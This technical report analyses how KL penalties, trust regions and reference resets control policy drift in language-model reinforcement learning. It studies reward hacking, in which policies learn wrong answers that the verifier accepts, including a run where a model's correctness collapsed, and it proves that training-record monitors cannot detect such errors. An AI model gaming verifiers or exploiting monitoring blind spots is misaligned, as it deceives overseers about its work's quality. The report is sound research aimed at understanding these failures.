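With δ at 0.2, a token that has moved by 0.1 keeps half its gradient if it is still moving away. When it has moved by 0.2, the gradient disappears, and at 0.3 it reverses at half strength. The penalty measures distance from the sampling policy, not from the reference policy.

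The factor old(token) prevents rare tokens from dominating. An earlier method, Simple Policy Optimization, has the same penalty without that factor, and its weight depends on the ratio. With a threshold of 0.2, the token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 would get a weight of −494 under that method and 0.995 under DRPO.

Standard divergences do not solve the problem, because training estimates them only from sampled tokens. The simplest sampled version of the KL divergence of the old policy from the new sets no point at which the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops rising. A lower-variance version can set one, but at a fixed ratio, as in PPO. A sampled total variation penalty gives the same push however far the token's probability has moved. All of these performed worse than DRPO in the experiments.

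The main comparison covered six settings, two of which used 8-bit numbers for some or all of the computation. DRPO matched or exceeded the best baseline's accuracy on AIME in every setting. Ratio-based methods often collapsed in the 8-bit settings. Training with no limit on policy drift sometimes did well, but it lost accuracy in three settings. In one of these, a four-billion-parameter model fell from 25% to 17%.

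The experiments, however, set δ at 12.5, even though a probability can't change by more than 1. With the formula as printed, every gradient weight would lie between 0.92 and 1.08, so no gradient could ever reverse. Yao and colleagues attribute most of DRPO's advantage to corrections outside the trust region, but they don't explain how that fits with this value. In their tuning runs, DPPO also performed about as well as DRPO in the setting that used 8-bit numbers throughout, once δ was raised to 0.6. The results support measuring shifts in probability more clearly than they support replacing the cut-off with a penalty.

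### How small differences add up

Limits at each token or decision don't determine how far apart two policies can end up over a whole episode. This matters most for agents that use tools, because an early choice changes what they see afterwards.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* proves its bound on the difference in score by running the two policies side by side with the same environment randomness. If their total variation is at most ε in every state they can reach, we can pair their random choices so that they agree with probability at least 1 − ε at each decision. After L decisions, they have followed the same path with probability at least (1 − ε)^L, and on the same path they receive the same score. If their paths differ, their scores differ by at most 1, because scores lie between 0 and 1. The expected scores therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^L, which is about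 0.39 in the earlier example of fifty decisions with ε at 0.01. A task that needs fifty correct decisions in a row can reach this bound, since a policy that always makes them succeeds every time, while one with a 1% chance of error at each decision succeeds in only 60.5% of attempts. In many tasks the difference is smaller, because an agent can notice a mistake and recover.

Keeping the difference below 0.05 over fifty decisions would require an ε of about 0.001. The requirement is much stricter if each token counts as a decision. In the tool-using experiments described below, the average episode contained about 11,000 generated tokens. Keeping the difference below even 0.39 would then require a total variation of at most about 0.00005 at each token. DPPO's thresholds are thousands of times larger, though at most tokens the policy changes by far less than they allow.

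### Four causes of drift in tool-using agents

Agents often train on the same small set of tasks many times, because environments with reliable checks are expensive to build. *Explore More, Drift Less* studies this case and gives four causes of what it calls policy drift. These causes include more than distance from the sampling policy, and their remedies use different kinds of control.

Without an anchor to the reference policy, repeated training on the same tasks reinforces whatever already earns reward, and the policy's *entropy* falls, meaning it concentrates its probability on fewer choices. A small KL penalty against the base model, with a coefficient of 0.0001, counters this. Some recipes drop this penalty, but they usually have a larger supply of fresh tasks.

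The CANOPY method avoids training on stale responses by taking only one gradient step per batch. In its main run, the measured divergence between the sampling policy and the policy being updated was zero at every step, so clipping had no effect.

If the loss averages over the tokens within each episode and then over episodes, each token in a long episode gets less weight than a token in a short one. This favours short episodes over long ones in which the agent recovers from errors. CANOPY instead averages over all the agent's tokens in the batch.

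Partial credit is a substitute reward that can pull the policy towards passing some of the tests instead of completing the task. CANOPY rewards an episode only if it passes every test.

The main experiment used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes and runs Python code to carry out everyday tasks across nine simulated applications, and unit tests check the final state. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained for 90 steps, making 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks per step. The large number of attempts helps because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts includes both a success and a failure 34% of the time, and a group of 32 does so 81% of the time.

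With a limit of 100 turns per episode, the trained model completed 83.2% of the standard test tasks, compared with 32.4% for the base model. At the 50-turn limit used in training, it completed 79.5%. *Explore More, Drift Less* then repeats the training with one part of the recipe changed at a time:

| Change to the recipe | Test tasks completed | Policy entropy at step 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 0.217 |
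| Partial credit for passing some tests | 77.7% | 0.194 |
| Averaging each episode separately | 74.1% | 0.140 |
| No tasks from the hardest group | 73.5% | 0.093 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% | 0.038 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1% | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% | 0.036 |

Without the KL penalty, training looked almost the same until about step 70. Then entropy collapsed and the score on the development tasks stopped improving, while the full recipe's score kept improving until the end. This is evidence for limiting drift from the reference policy when tasks repeat, although each row comes from a single training run. Evaluation noise alone has a standard error of about half a point, and variation between runs could add much more.

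The largest loss, 17.4 points, came from splitting each batch into two updates. This doubled the number of updates and halved the data behind each one, so stale data may not be the only cause. The KL divergence from the sampling policy averaged only 0.00016, and clipping affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens, so a slightly tighter clipping range would have affected few tokens. This run also kept the KL penalty against the base model, but at the strength used, entropy still collapsed as far as it did without the penalty.

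Similar principles raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, from 31.3% to 47.9%. That experiment needed a KL coefficient of 0.01, a hundred times larger than in AppWorld, so the right coefficient doesn't transfer between environments.

Faults in the checking system affected results as much as many of these choices did. Runs levelled off near 47% before the team made the AppWorld server stable, and similar recipes later reached 73% to 74%. Some episodes had failed because the server crashed. Scoring them as zero would penalize the policy for actions that may have been correct, so CANOPY discards an episode when the server flags the failure as a server error.

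The evidence on substitute rewards is weaker. Giving partial credit lowered the score by only 1.8 points, which the paper treats as suggestive. The paper also argues that a reward for complete success leaves no proxy for the policy to drift towards, but this is true only if the tests cover the whole task. AppWorld also uses unit tests to score the final model, so its results can't show how many successful episodes were errors that the tests accepted. The paper leaves partly verifiable tasks as an open problem.

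## How does a penalty for leaving a reference model work?

With a KL penalty, moving away from the reference policy improves the training objective only if it brings enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. In the AppWorld experiments, a small KL penalty against the base model helped keep the policy's entropy from collapsing.

The reference policy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example responses. The reference policy needs no gradients, but it must process every response that the policy generates, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes as resource-intensive at scale. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) also uses "reference policy" for the previous iterate in PPO, which this report calls the sampling policy.

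### The objective and its optimum

For one prompt, training with a KL penalty maximizes

objective(policy) = average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The coefficient β is a price, in units of reward per nat of divergence. If the policy could be any probability distribution over responses, the best one would be

best(y) = reference(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the sum of reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum thus keeps the reference policy's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward.

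To see why, take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β · ln( best(y) / reference(y) ) + β · ln Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

objective(policy) = β · ln Z − β · KL(policy ‖ best)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals the optimal policy. Any other policy therefore falls short of the maximum by β times its divergence from the optimal policy.

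Training may stop well short of this optimum. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by training a small version of GPT-2 to continue text in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so they could estimate the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the policy still received noticeably less reward than the optimum at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

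### Why the direction matters

The penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so the divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy never gives. The optimal policy therefore never gives such a response, however large the reward. The formula for the optimal policy leads to the same result, because it multiplies the reference policy's probability, which is zero here, by a finite factor.

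Dropping a response increases the divergence much less than adding a new one. A policy that gives only one response, to which the reference gave a probability of 0.3, has a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. In the opposite direction, KL(reference ‖ policy), dropping a response would make the divergence infinite, but adding a new one would not. The literature is inconsistent about which direction is the "reverse" KL, so writing out the order is safer.

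*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a language model's token probabilities are usually above zero, but the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. If a response has a reference probability of one in a billion and a reward of 1, and all others earn nothing, the optimal policy with β at 0.5 gives it a probability of about seven in a billion. That probability reaches one half only when β falls to about 0.048. Even then, training would probably never sample the response or reward it. This applies equally to an unusual correct proof and to an unusual way of fooling the verifier.

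### An example with three kinds of answer

The numbers in this example are invented, and the results are calculated from them using the formula. A reference policy's answers are correct with probability 0.3, wrong but accepted by the verifier with probability 0.1, and rejected with probability 0.6. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts, whether correct or wrong, and 0 to those it rejects.

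With β at 0.5, the reward factor is exp(1/0.5) = 7.39 for accepted answers and 1 for rejected ones. The weights before normalization are therefore

- Correct answers: 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.217
- Accepted errors: 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739
- Rejected answers: 0.6 × 1 = 0.600

They add up to Z = 3.556. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17. Each accepted answer is now 2.08 times as likely as before, and each rejected one 0.28 times as likely, so

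KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.831 · ln 2.08 + 0.169 · ln 0.28 ≈ 0.39 nats

Other values of β move the policy by different amounts:

| β | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | KL from reference, nats | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
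| Approaching 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The hacked share is the same in every row because correct answers and accepted errors earn the same reward and get the same factor. A stronger penalty therefore reduces both in the same proportion. As the penalty weakens, decision quality rises from 0.30 to at most 0.75, and accepted errors rise from 10% to 25% of all responses.

The penalty also discourages improvements that the verifier can't detect. A policy could keep the acceptance rate at 0.831 but replace every accepted error with a correct answer. Its reward would stay the same, but its divergence would rise from 0.39 to 0.63 nats, so the objective would fall by 0.12. At a given acceptance rate, the penalty is lowest when the accepted answers keep the reference policy's mix of correct and incorrect answers.

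At the exact optimum, the hacked share stays constant as β changes if accepted errors and correct answers earn equal rewards. Before training reaches the optimum, the share can change depending on how the policy learns. A learned judge may also score accepted errors above correct answers. If it gave accepted errors 1.2 and correct answers 1, the hacked share at the optimum would be 0.33 with β at 0.5 and 0.71 with β at 0.1, so a stronger penalty would reduce it.

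### Estimating the divergence

Trainers estimate the divergence from sampled responses, usually token by token, with one of three formulas that a blog post by John Schulman popularized. For a sampled response or token y, let ρ be policy(y)/reference(y). For the policy trained with β at 0.5, the formulas give:

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | ln ρ | ½ (ln ρ)² | ln ρ + 1/ρ − 1 |
| Accepted answer | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
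| Rejected answer | −1.27 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| Average over the policy's answers | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

On average, k1 and k3 equal the true divergence, but k2 is slightly too low. Individual k1 values vary more than k3 values and can be negative, although the true divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* addresses both problems with a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average.

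All these averages assume that the responses come from the policy itself. According to the documentation for PyTorch's TorchRL library, k3 no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction when the tokens come from another source. Stale responses can therefore distort both the measured distance from the reference policy and the estimated effect of an update.

### In the reward or in the loss

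Trainers can put the penalty in two places. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the reward:

penalized reward = r(y) − β · ln( policy(y) / reference(y) )

The training algorithm then treats the result like any other score. Lambert explains that PPO usually subtracts a separate penalty at each token, while the simpler REINFORCE leave-one-out algorithm subtracts the total for the response. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss, the quantity the optimizer minimizes, and differentiates the estimate directly.

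The placement matters because the policy affects the average divergence through both the estimate for each response and how often that response occurs. A penalty in the loss accounts only for the first effect, and a penalty in the reward accounts only for the second. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that an accurate estimate of the divergence can therefore produce the wrong gradient.

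With k1 in the loss, the average gradient is zero. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the gradient contributions from different responses cancel on average, and the term adds noise but no penalty. With k3 in the loss, the gradient is that of KL(reference ‖ policy) instead of the intended KL(policy ‖ reference). In the three-answer example, training would then settle at about 0.57, 0.19 and 0.24 instead of 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17. The hacked share would still be 0.25. Although k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, it gives the correct gradient for a single decision.

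The k1 penalty belongs in the reward. At the optimum in the example, an accepted answer has a penalized reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.63. A rejected answer gets 0 from the verifier, but it is less likely than under the reference policy, so its k1 value is negative and the penalty adds 0.5 × 1.27 = 0.63 to its reward. All answers then have the same penalized reward, so training does not systematically change their probabilities.

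Putting k3 in the reward destroys this balance. Accepted answers get 0.89 and rejected ones −0.64, so training pushes rejected answers even further below their reference probability. As they become rarer, the term 1/ρ grows and so does their penalty, so a penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference drives it away.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested these combinations by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with known answers. With k1 in the loss, several runs became unstable. With k3 in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely at all four values of β tested. Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better models. With β at 0.05, its average relative advantage over k3 in the loss was 6% for one model and 16% for the other on mathematics tests,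 and 19% and 4%, respectively, on university science questions.

Tang and Munos found a smaller effect in ordinary reward training. With an eight-billion-parameter model and β at 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient for k1 gave similar rewards at the same divergence. They suggest the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference. When they trained the same size of model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence, the correct gradient reduced the divergence while k3 in the loss made little progress. Shah and colleagues used a much stronger penalty in their main comparison, which may explain why the penalty's form mattered more.

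Even a correct gradient at each token misses how early tokens affect drift later in the response. Some early tokens may lead to continuations with much more drift than others, but a loss that sums separate token penalties gives no gradient for avoiding those continuations. The full gradient penalizes each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. In the imitation experiment, using the full gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level version.

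### Setting the price

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings were best when β was around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor when it was 0 or 2. The best value depends on the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned judge's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's responses.

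In GRPO, the effective strength of the penalty varies from prompt to prompt, because GRPO divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty in the loss. If half the responses to a prompt pass, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the effective β is half its nominal value. If only 1% pass, it is about a tenth. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, on prompts where almost all responses pass or almost all fail. On a prompt that the policy almost always fails, the weaker penalty helps a rare success become common quickly, whether it is a correct answer or a wrong answer that passed.

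A fixed β does not fix the final divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, they instead chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

error = clip( (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

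If the target divergence is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the clip function reduces to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in about 35 batches. PPO's adaptive penalty reacts much faster, but it controls distance from the sampling policy rather than from the reference model.

The team used targets of 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 for positive sentiment. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03, depending on the dataset.

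If the penalty's weight adjusts too slowly, the policy can move too far from the reference model before the penalty is strong enough to restrain it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive controller for this weight started to lose reward partway through training. The paper attributes this to a large deviation from the original policy, which made the penalty outweigh the reward. PPO without the penalty reached a higher reward but moved much further from the original policy. The comparison covered one small model, and the policies were scored by the same learned reward model used to train them, so it doesn't show which policy was better at the intended task.

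### A price or a ceiling

A hard budget sets a maximum divergence B and lets the policy earn as much reward as it can within it:

maximize the average reward, subject to KL(policy ‖ reference) ≤ B

If the budget restricts the policy, the exact optimum has the same form as before, with β set so that the divergence equals B. In the three-answer example, a budget of 0.39 nats gives the same policy as a β of 0.5, and therefore the same hacked share. A budget above 0.92 nats has no effect, because the policy can get every answer accepted without exceeding it.

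A penalty and a fixed limit on divergence respond differently when rewards change. If the reward for each accepted answer rises from 1 to 2 and β stays at 0.5, the optimal divergence doubles from 0.39 to 0.78 nats and the acceptance rate rises from 83% to 97%. Under a limit of 0.39 nats, the policy does not change. A limit therefore gives firmer control when a learned judge might assign unexpectedly high scores to bad responses, while a penalty is more flexible when large rewards reflect real improvements.

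When the measured divergence is below the target, Ziegler and colleagues' controller lowers β, which encourages the policy to move further from the reference. The controller therefore steers the divergence towards the target instead of imposing a ceiling, even if the best policy lies closer to the reference.

Some researchers also set a limit on KL divergence by hand. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive penalty and discarded any run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because its authors associated larger values with repetitive reward hacking. This rule is applied after training, so it screens out suspect models but does not keep any run within the limit.

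### Moving the reference

As a policy improves, the penalty for its distance from the original model can grow until it blocks further learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that this KL term may come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. Its remedy is a *reference reset*, in which the trainer periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's memory of earlier steps. The measured divergence then drops to zero, and the policy can move again.

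Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse resets as a series of separate problems, each with a KL penalty against the policy from the previous round. If training solves every round exactly, the policy after t rounds is

policy_t(y) ∝ original reference(y) · exp( t · r(y)/β )

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs dividing by its total. This is the optimum for a single fixed reference with a price of β/t. In the three-answer example with β at 0.5, three rounds give:

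| Round | Accepted answers | KL from the current reference, nats | KL from the original reference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.1% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.02 | 0.89 |

A trainer who watches only the current penalty would see it shrink while total drift more than doubles. Even a hard cap on drift in each round no longer limits the total. The hacked share stays at 0.25 because each round multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and accepted errors by the same factor.

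Huang and colleagues argue that resets can make the optimum easier to reach, even though a lower β gives the same optimum. With a fixed reference, getting within ε of the maximum reward requires a penalty of the order of ε, which is so weak that the policy can drift early in training. They construct a case in which the original model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time, but REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO and GRPO derive, drives that probability almost to zero even as the average reward rises. The policy then rarely samples the best response, and the number of steps needed to recover it grows exponentially with 1/√ε, even with exact gradients. A variant of PPO with resets needs only about 1/ε³ steps in the same case, because each round can use a strong penalty and still make progress.

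Their guarantees for complete algorithms assume a simplified model that adjusts weights on fixed features. They also define the best responses as those with the highest reward, so a method that preserves the probability of finding them also preserves the probability of wrong responses that are rewarded as correct.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a learned judge to compare resetting the reference model with keeping the original reference and reducing the penalty coefficient β to β/i in round i. The two methods have the same exact optima, but resets worked better in training. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the region where the previous round found good results, whereas a smaller β lets it leave. For a one-billion-parameter model trained to write summaries, longer intervals between resets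 also gave a better trade-off between divergence and the score from a more trusted judge.

A reset can also come at a particular stage of training instead of after a fixed number of steps. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) gradually teaches a model to reason in another language. It resets the reference and applies a KL penalty late in training, when the task requires almost all of the reasoning to be in the target language. Removing the reset and the penalty together substantially lowered performance, but this comparison can't separate the benefit of the new reference from that of the penalty.

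## What can a limit on drift guarantee when the verifier misses errors?

A tight limit on drift keeps the policy's responses close to the reference policy's, so its decision quality must also stay close, even when nobody knows which accepted responses are wrong. This guarantee weakens quickly as the divergence grows, and a limit set at the divergences that some training runs have aimed for guarantees almost nothing.

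### How much quality a given drift can cost

*Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, connects the two measures of distance:

total variation ≤ √( KL / 2 )

Total variation limits how much the probability of any event can change, including the event that the verifier accepts a wrong response. The same limit applies to the average of any quality score between 0 and 1, because that average equals the probability that the score exceeds a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each threshold defines an event. Average quality therefore can't change by more than √(KL/2), no matter which errors the verifier misses.

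The bound limits the loss to 0.1 at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it reaches 1, which allows any loss. The two-answer policy described earlier lost 0.4 in quality at 0.51 nats, where the bound is 0.5, so the bound isn't very loose there. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a tighter bound above about 1.59 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). That bound never reaches 1, but at 6 nats it still allows a loss of 0.999.

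A sharper limit is available when the reference policy seldom makes accepted errors. Pinsker's inequality simplifies the exact divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), solving the exact expression numerically always gives a bound at least as tight. The last column below gives this numerical bound for a reference policy that makes accepted errors 1% of the time.

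| KL from the reference, nats | Largest change in quality (Pinsker) | Highest possible rate of accepted errors, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 2 | No limit | 58% |
| 6 | No limit | 100% |

Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 and 10 nats in their language model experiments, and the project that discarded suspect runs used a cut-off of 20 nats. All three values are far beyond the range in which either bound is useful, though they are targets and a cut-off, not measured results.

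Per-token figures can be misleadingly small, because the inequality applies to the divergence of the whole response. GRPO's objective averages the penalty over the tokens in each response (*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, 2026), and the k3 formula estimates the divergence at a single token (*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, 2026). An average of 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens comes to 10 nats. Keeping a 1,000-token response within 0.02 nats would require an average of at most 0.00002 nats per token.

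A KL penalty also limits drift, though less directly than a hard budget. Moya and colleagues show that, if training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient in very small steps,

KL(policy ‖ reference) ≤ (acceptance rate now − acceptance rate at the start) / β

Training of this kind never lowers the penalized objective, so the gain in reward must be at least as large as the penalty. Together with Pinsker's inequality, this means that no probability can change by more than 1/(2β). Setting β to 5 therefore limits any loss of quality to 0.1, but it limits any improvement to 0.1 as well. In the earlier three-answer example, the optimal policy with β = 5 would raise the acceptance rate only from 40% to 45%. With β = 0.05, the bound is 10, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 1 anyway.

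Limits on distance from the sampling policy give no such guarantee for a whole run, because small changes can add up over many updates.

### Why the hacked share can grow

Pinsker's inequality limits the size of a change in quality but not its direction. The exact optimum under a KL penalty seems to offer some reassurance about direction, because it multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and accepted errors by the same factor. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the optimal policies for GRPO with pass/fail rewards and proved that repeated rounds lead to a higher probability of passing the verifier than the reference policy had. If the share of accepted answers that are wrong also stayed fixed, correct answers would become more common too.

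The share of accepted responses that are wrong stays fixed only within each prompt. For example, suppose the reference policy answers an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time, with no accepted errors, and a hard prompt correctly 5% of the time, with accepted errors another 5% of the time. Over both prompts, 5% of accepted responses are wrong. Training until the verifier accepts everything leaves the hard prompt's share at one half but raises the overall share to 25%, because the hard prompt now supplies half of all accepted responses. Overall correctness still rises from 47.5% to 75%.

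The formula for the exact optimum assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. Training a neural network can't do this because the responses share parameters, so errors the verifier misses can do more damage than the formula implies. For example, if training rewards copying a hint on one prompt, copying can become more likely on every prompt.

A small calculation shows the effect. Take the three-answer example again, but allow training to adjust only one number, x. Raising x multiplies the weight of correct answers by x and the weight of accepted errors by x², perhaps because both have a format that passes the verifier and the errors have it more strongly. The best available value of x then gives:

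| β | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 33% | 29% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 58% | 11% | 65% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Here a stronger penalty protects decision quality, whereas it only slowed improvement when the probabilities could be adjusted freely. If the correct answers had been the ones with the stronger format, the same penalty would have limited the fall in the share of hacked answers.

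The hacked share can also change on the way to the optimum. Moya and colleagues give an example with one parameter per response, in which the gradient for each accepted response is proportional to its current probability, so the larger accepted group grows faster. If 10% of responses are correct, 30% are accepted errors and 60% are rejected, one gradient step of size 1 raises the hacked share from 75% to 77%. A KL penalty would bring it back to 75% only if training continued for long enough.

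### Hack bias and leakage

Moya and colleagues derive a general condition for the hacked share to grow. They divide responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely fastest. If q is the hacked share, it grows when

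(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when the parameter change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. It can be negative, in which case learning to avoid rejection also helps correct responses gain on accepted errors. The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a larger share tends to grow faster.

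Correctness can still rise while the hacked share grows, if acceptance rises enough. At an acceptance rate of 60% and a hacked share of 30%, a one-point rise in acceptance adds 0.7 points of correctness if the share stays fixed. If the share also rises by two points, that subtracts about 1.2 points, so correctness falls by about half a point. Reward hacking occurs once the loss from the growing share exceeds the gain from higher acceptance.

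The team tested the condition on a problem small enough to compute every gradient exactly, with eight prompts, 48 possible responses to each, and four parameters shared across the prompts. In the main comparison, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at four times the hacked share, so the hacked share should initially grow if it starts above 25%. When it started at 10%, correctness rose throughout the recorded training. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. A small neural network showed the same pattern.

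Another test kept the starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the *rejected* responses. Correctness rose with acceptance when this change made leakage strongly negative, but fell after a brief rise when it made leakage positive. The initial number of accepted errors is therefore not enough to predict how training will affect correctness.

The condition describes only the direction of change at one moment, under exact gradients and a fixed verifier, and the gradients change as the policy changes. It also assumes training without a KL penalty, which would add its own term to the gradient. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, total correctness can also fall because training may reduce the probability of those responses faster than it raises the probability of accepted correct ones.

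### The language model run

The digit-replacement experiment from the start of the report shows that reward hacking can also occur with noisy gradients and ordinary optimizer steps. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen2-0.5B model passed the verifier on 69.5% of test responses and was correct on 30.5%. After GRPO on only 320 responses, it passed on 99.4% and was correct on 2.2%, and the hacked share had risen from 56% to 98%. All five runs moved in the same direction. A second starting model, trained on more demonstrations of both correct answers and accepted errors, fell from 31.2% to 0.5% correct.

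Training took at most one gradient step per batch, so every update used responses from the current policy. Reward hacking could therefore occur without any drift between the sampling policy and the policy being updated, and a clipping rule would have had no effect.

The run used no KL penalty, so it doesn't show how well one would have worked. But moving from the reported starting proportions of correct, incorrect but accepted, and rejected responses to the final ones requires a divergence of at least 0.8 nats from the starting model. A hard limit of 6 nats would therefore have guaranteed almost nothing, while a limit of 0.1 nats would have made this collapse impossible and, by Pinsker's inequality, kept correctness from falling by more than 22 percentage points.

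### What the training record can't reveal

A trainer might search the training record for errors that the verifier accepted, then adjust the penalty accordingly. Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what such a record can guarantee. The record they consider includes every prompt, sampled response and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but no information about correctness apart from the verdicts.

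The first result is that a monitor using only the training record can't reliably detect that the verifier has accepted errors. Suppose a verifier accepts 1,000 programs. In one case they are all correct, and in another 400 have a bug that the tests miss. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so with the same random choices, training draws the same responses and makes the same updates. The two records are therefore identical, and the monitor must raise an alarm in both cases or in neither.

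A monitor cannot reliably *identify* which accepted responses are wrong, even if the trainer knows that some are. Swapping the labels in any possible division of the accepted responses into correct and wrong leaves the record unchanged. The monitor's output for each response therefore stays the same, although the right answer has reversed. For any accepted response, the monitor must have an error rate of at least one half under one of the two labellings.

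The third result concerns *selective control*, which means reducing the probability of accepted errors without reducing the probability of correct responses. An update that achieves this under one labelling reduces the probability of correct responses under the swapped one, without reducing that of accepted errors. A method that relies only on the record makes the same update in both cases, so it can't guarantee selective control.

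An appendix extends the third limit to regularization. A KL penalty depends only on the policy and the reference policy. Swapping the labels changes neither, so no choice of β can guarantee selective control under every possible labelling. The same reasoning applies to a trust region, which depends only on the policy and the sampling policy.

The small problem illustrates this conflict with another regularizer, which penalizes large reward gradients instead of drift. With no penalty, training met the conditions for selective control at every recorded time under one labelling and never under the other. With the strongest penalty tested, the second labelling benefited instead, but training met the conditions under it less than a quarter of the time. Training never met the conditions under both labellings at once at any setting.

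A penalty for departing from the reference policy can even undo progress. In another example from the appendix, the verifier accepts two responses, one correct and one wrong, and the policy already favours the correct one more than the reference policy does. Both responses earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either. A penalty for departing from the reference policy's ratio between the two then shifts probability back to the wrong one.

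These results cover the worst case, including odd labellings such as one that counts ordinary working programs as wrong. Someone who reads a program and finds stored answers to the three test inputs has good reason to reject it, but that judgement uses knowledge of the task, which the theorems exclude. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor may succeed on a particular task, and that extra knowledge can remove the obstacle. Such knowledge could also include an independent estimate of how often the reference policy makes accepted errors. Combined with a tight KL budget, this estimate would limit how common accepted errors can become, though it wouldn't show which responses they are.

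### When the reward has no upper limit

The results so far concern pass/fail rewards. Learned judges often give scores with no fixed maximum, which creates a different problem for KL penalties. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as a response's true utility plus an error, and examines how much average reward a policy can gain for a given divergence from the reference.

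The guarantee depends on how common extreme rewards are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

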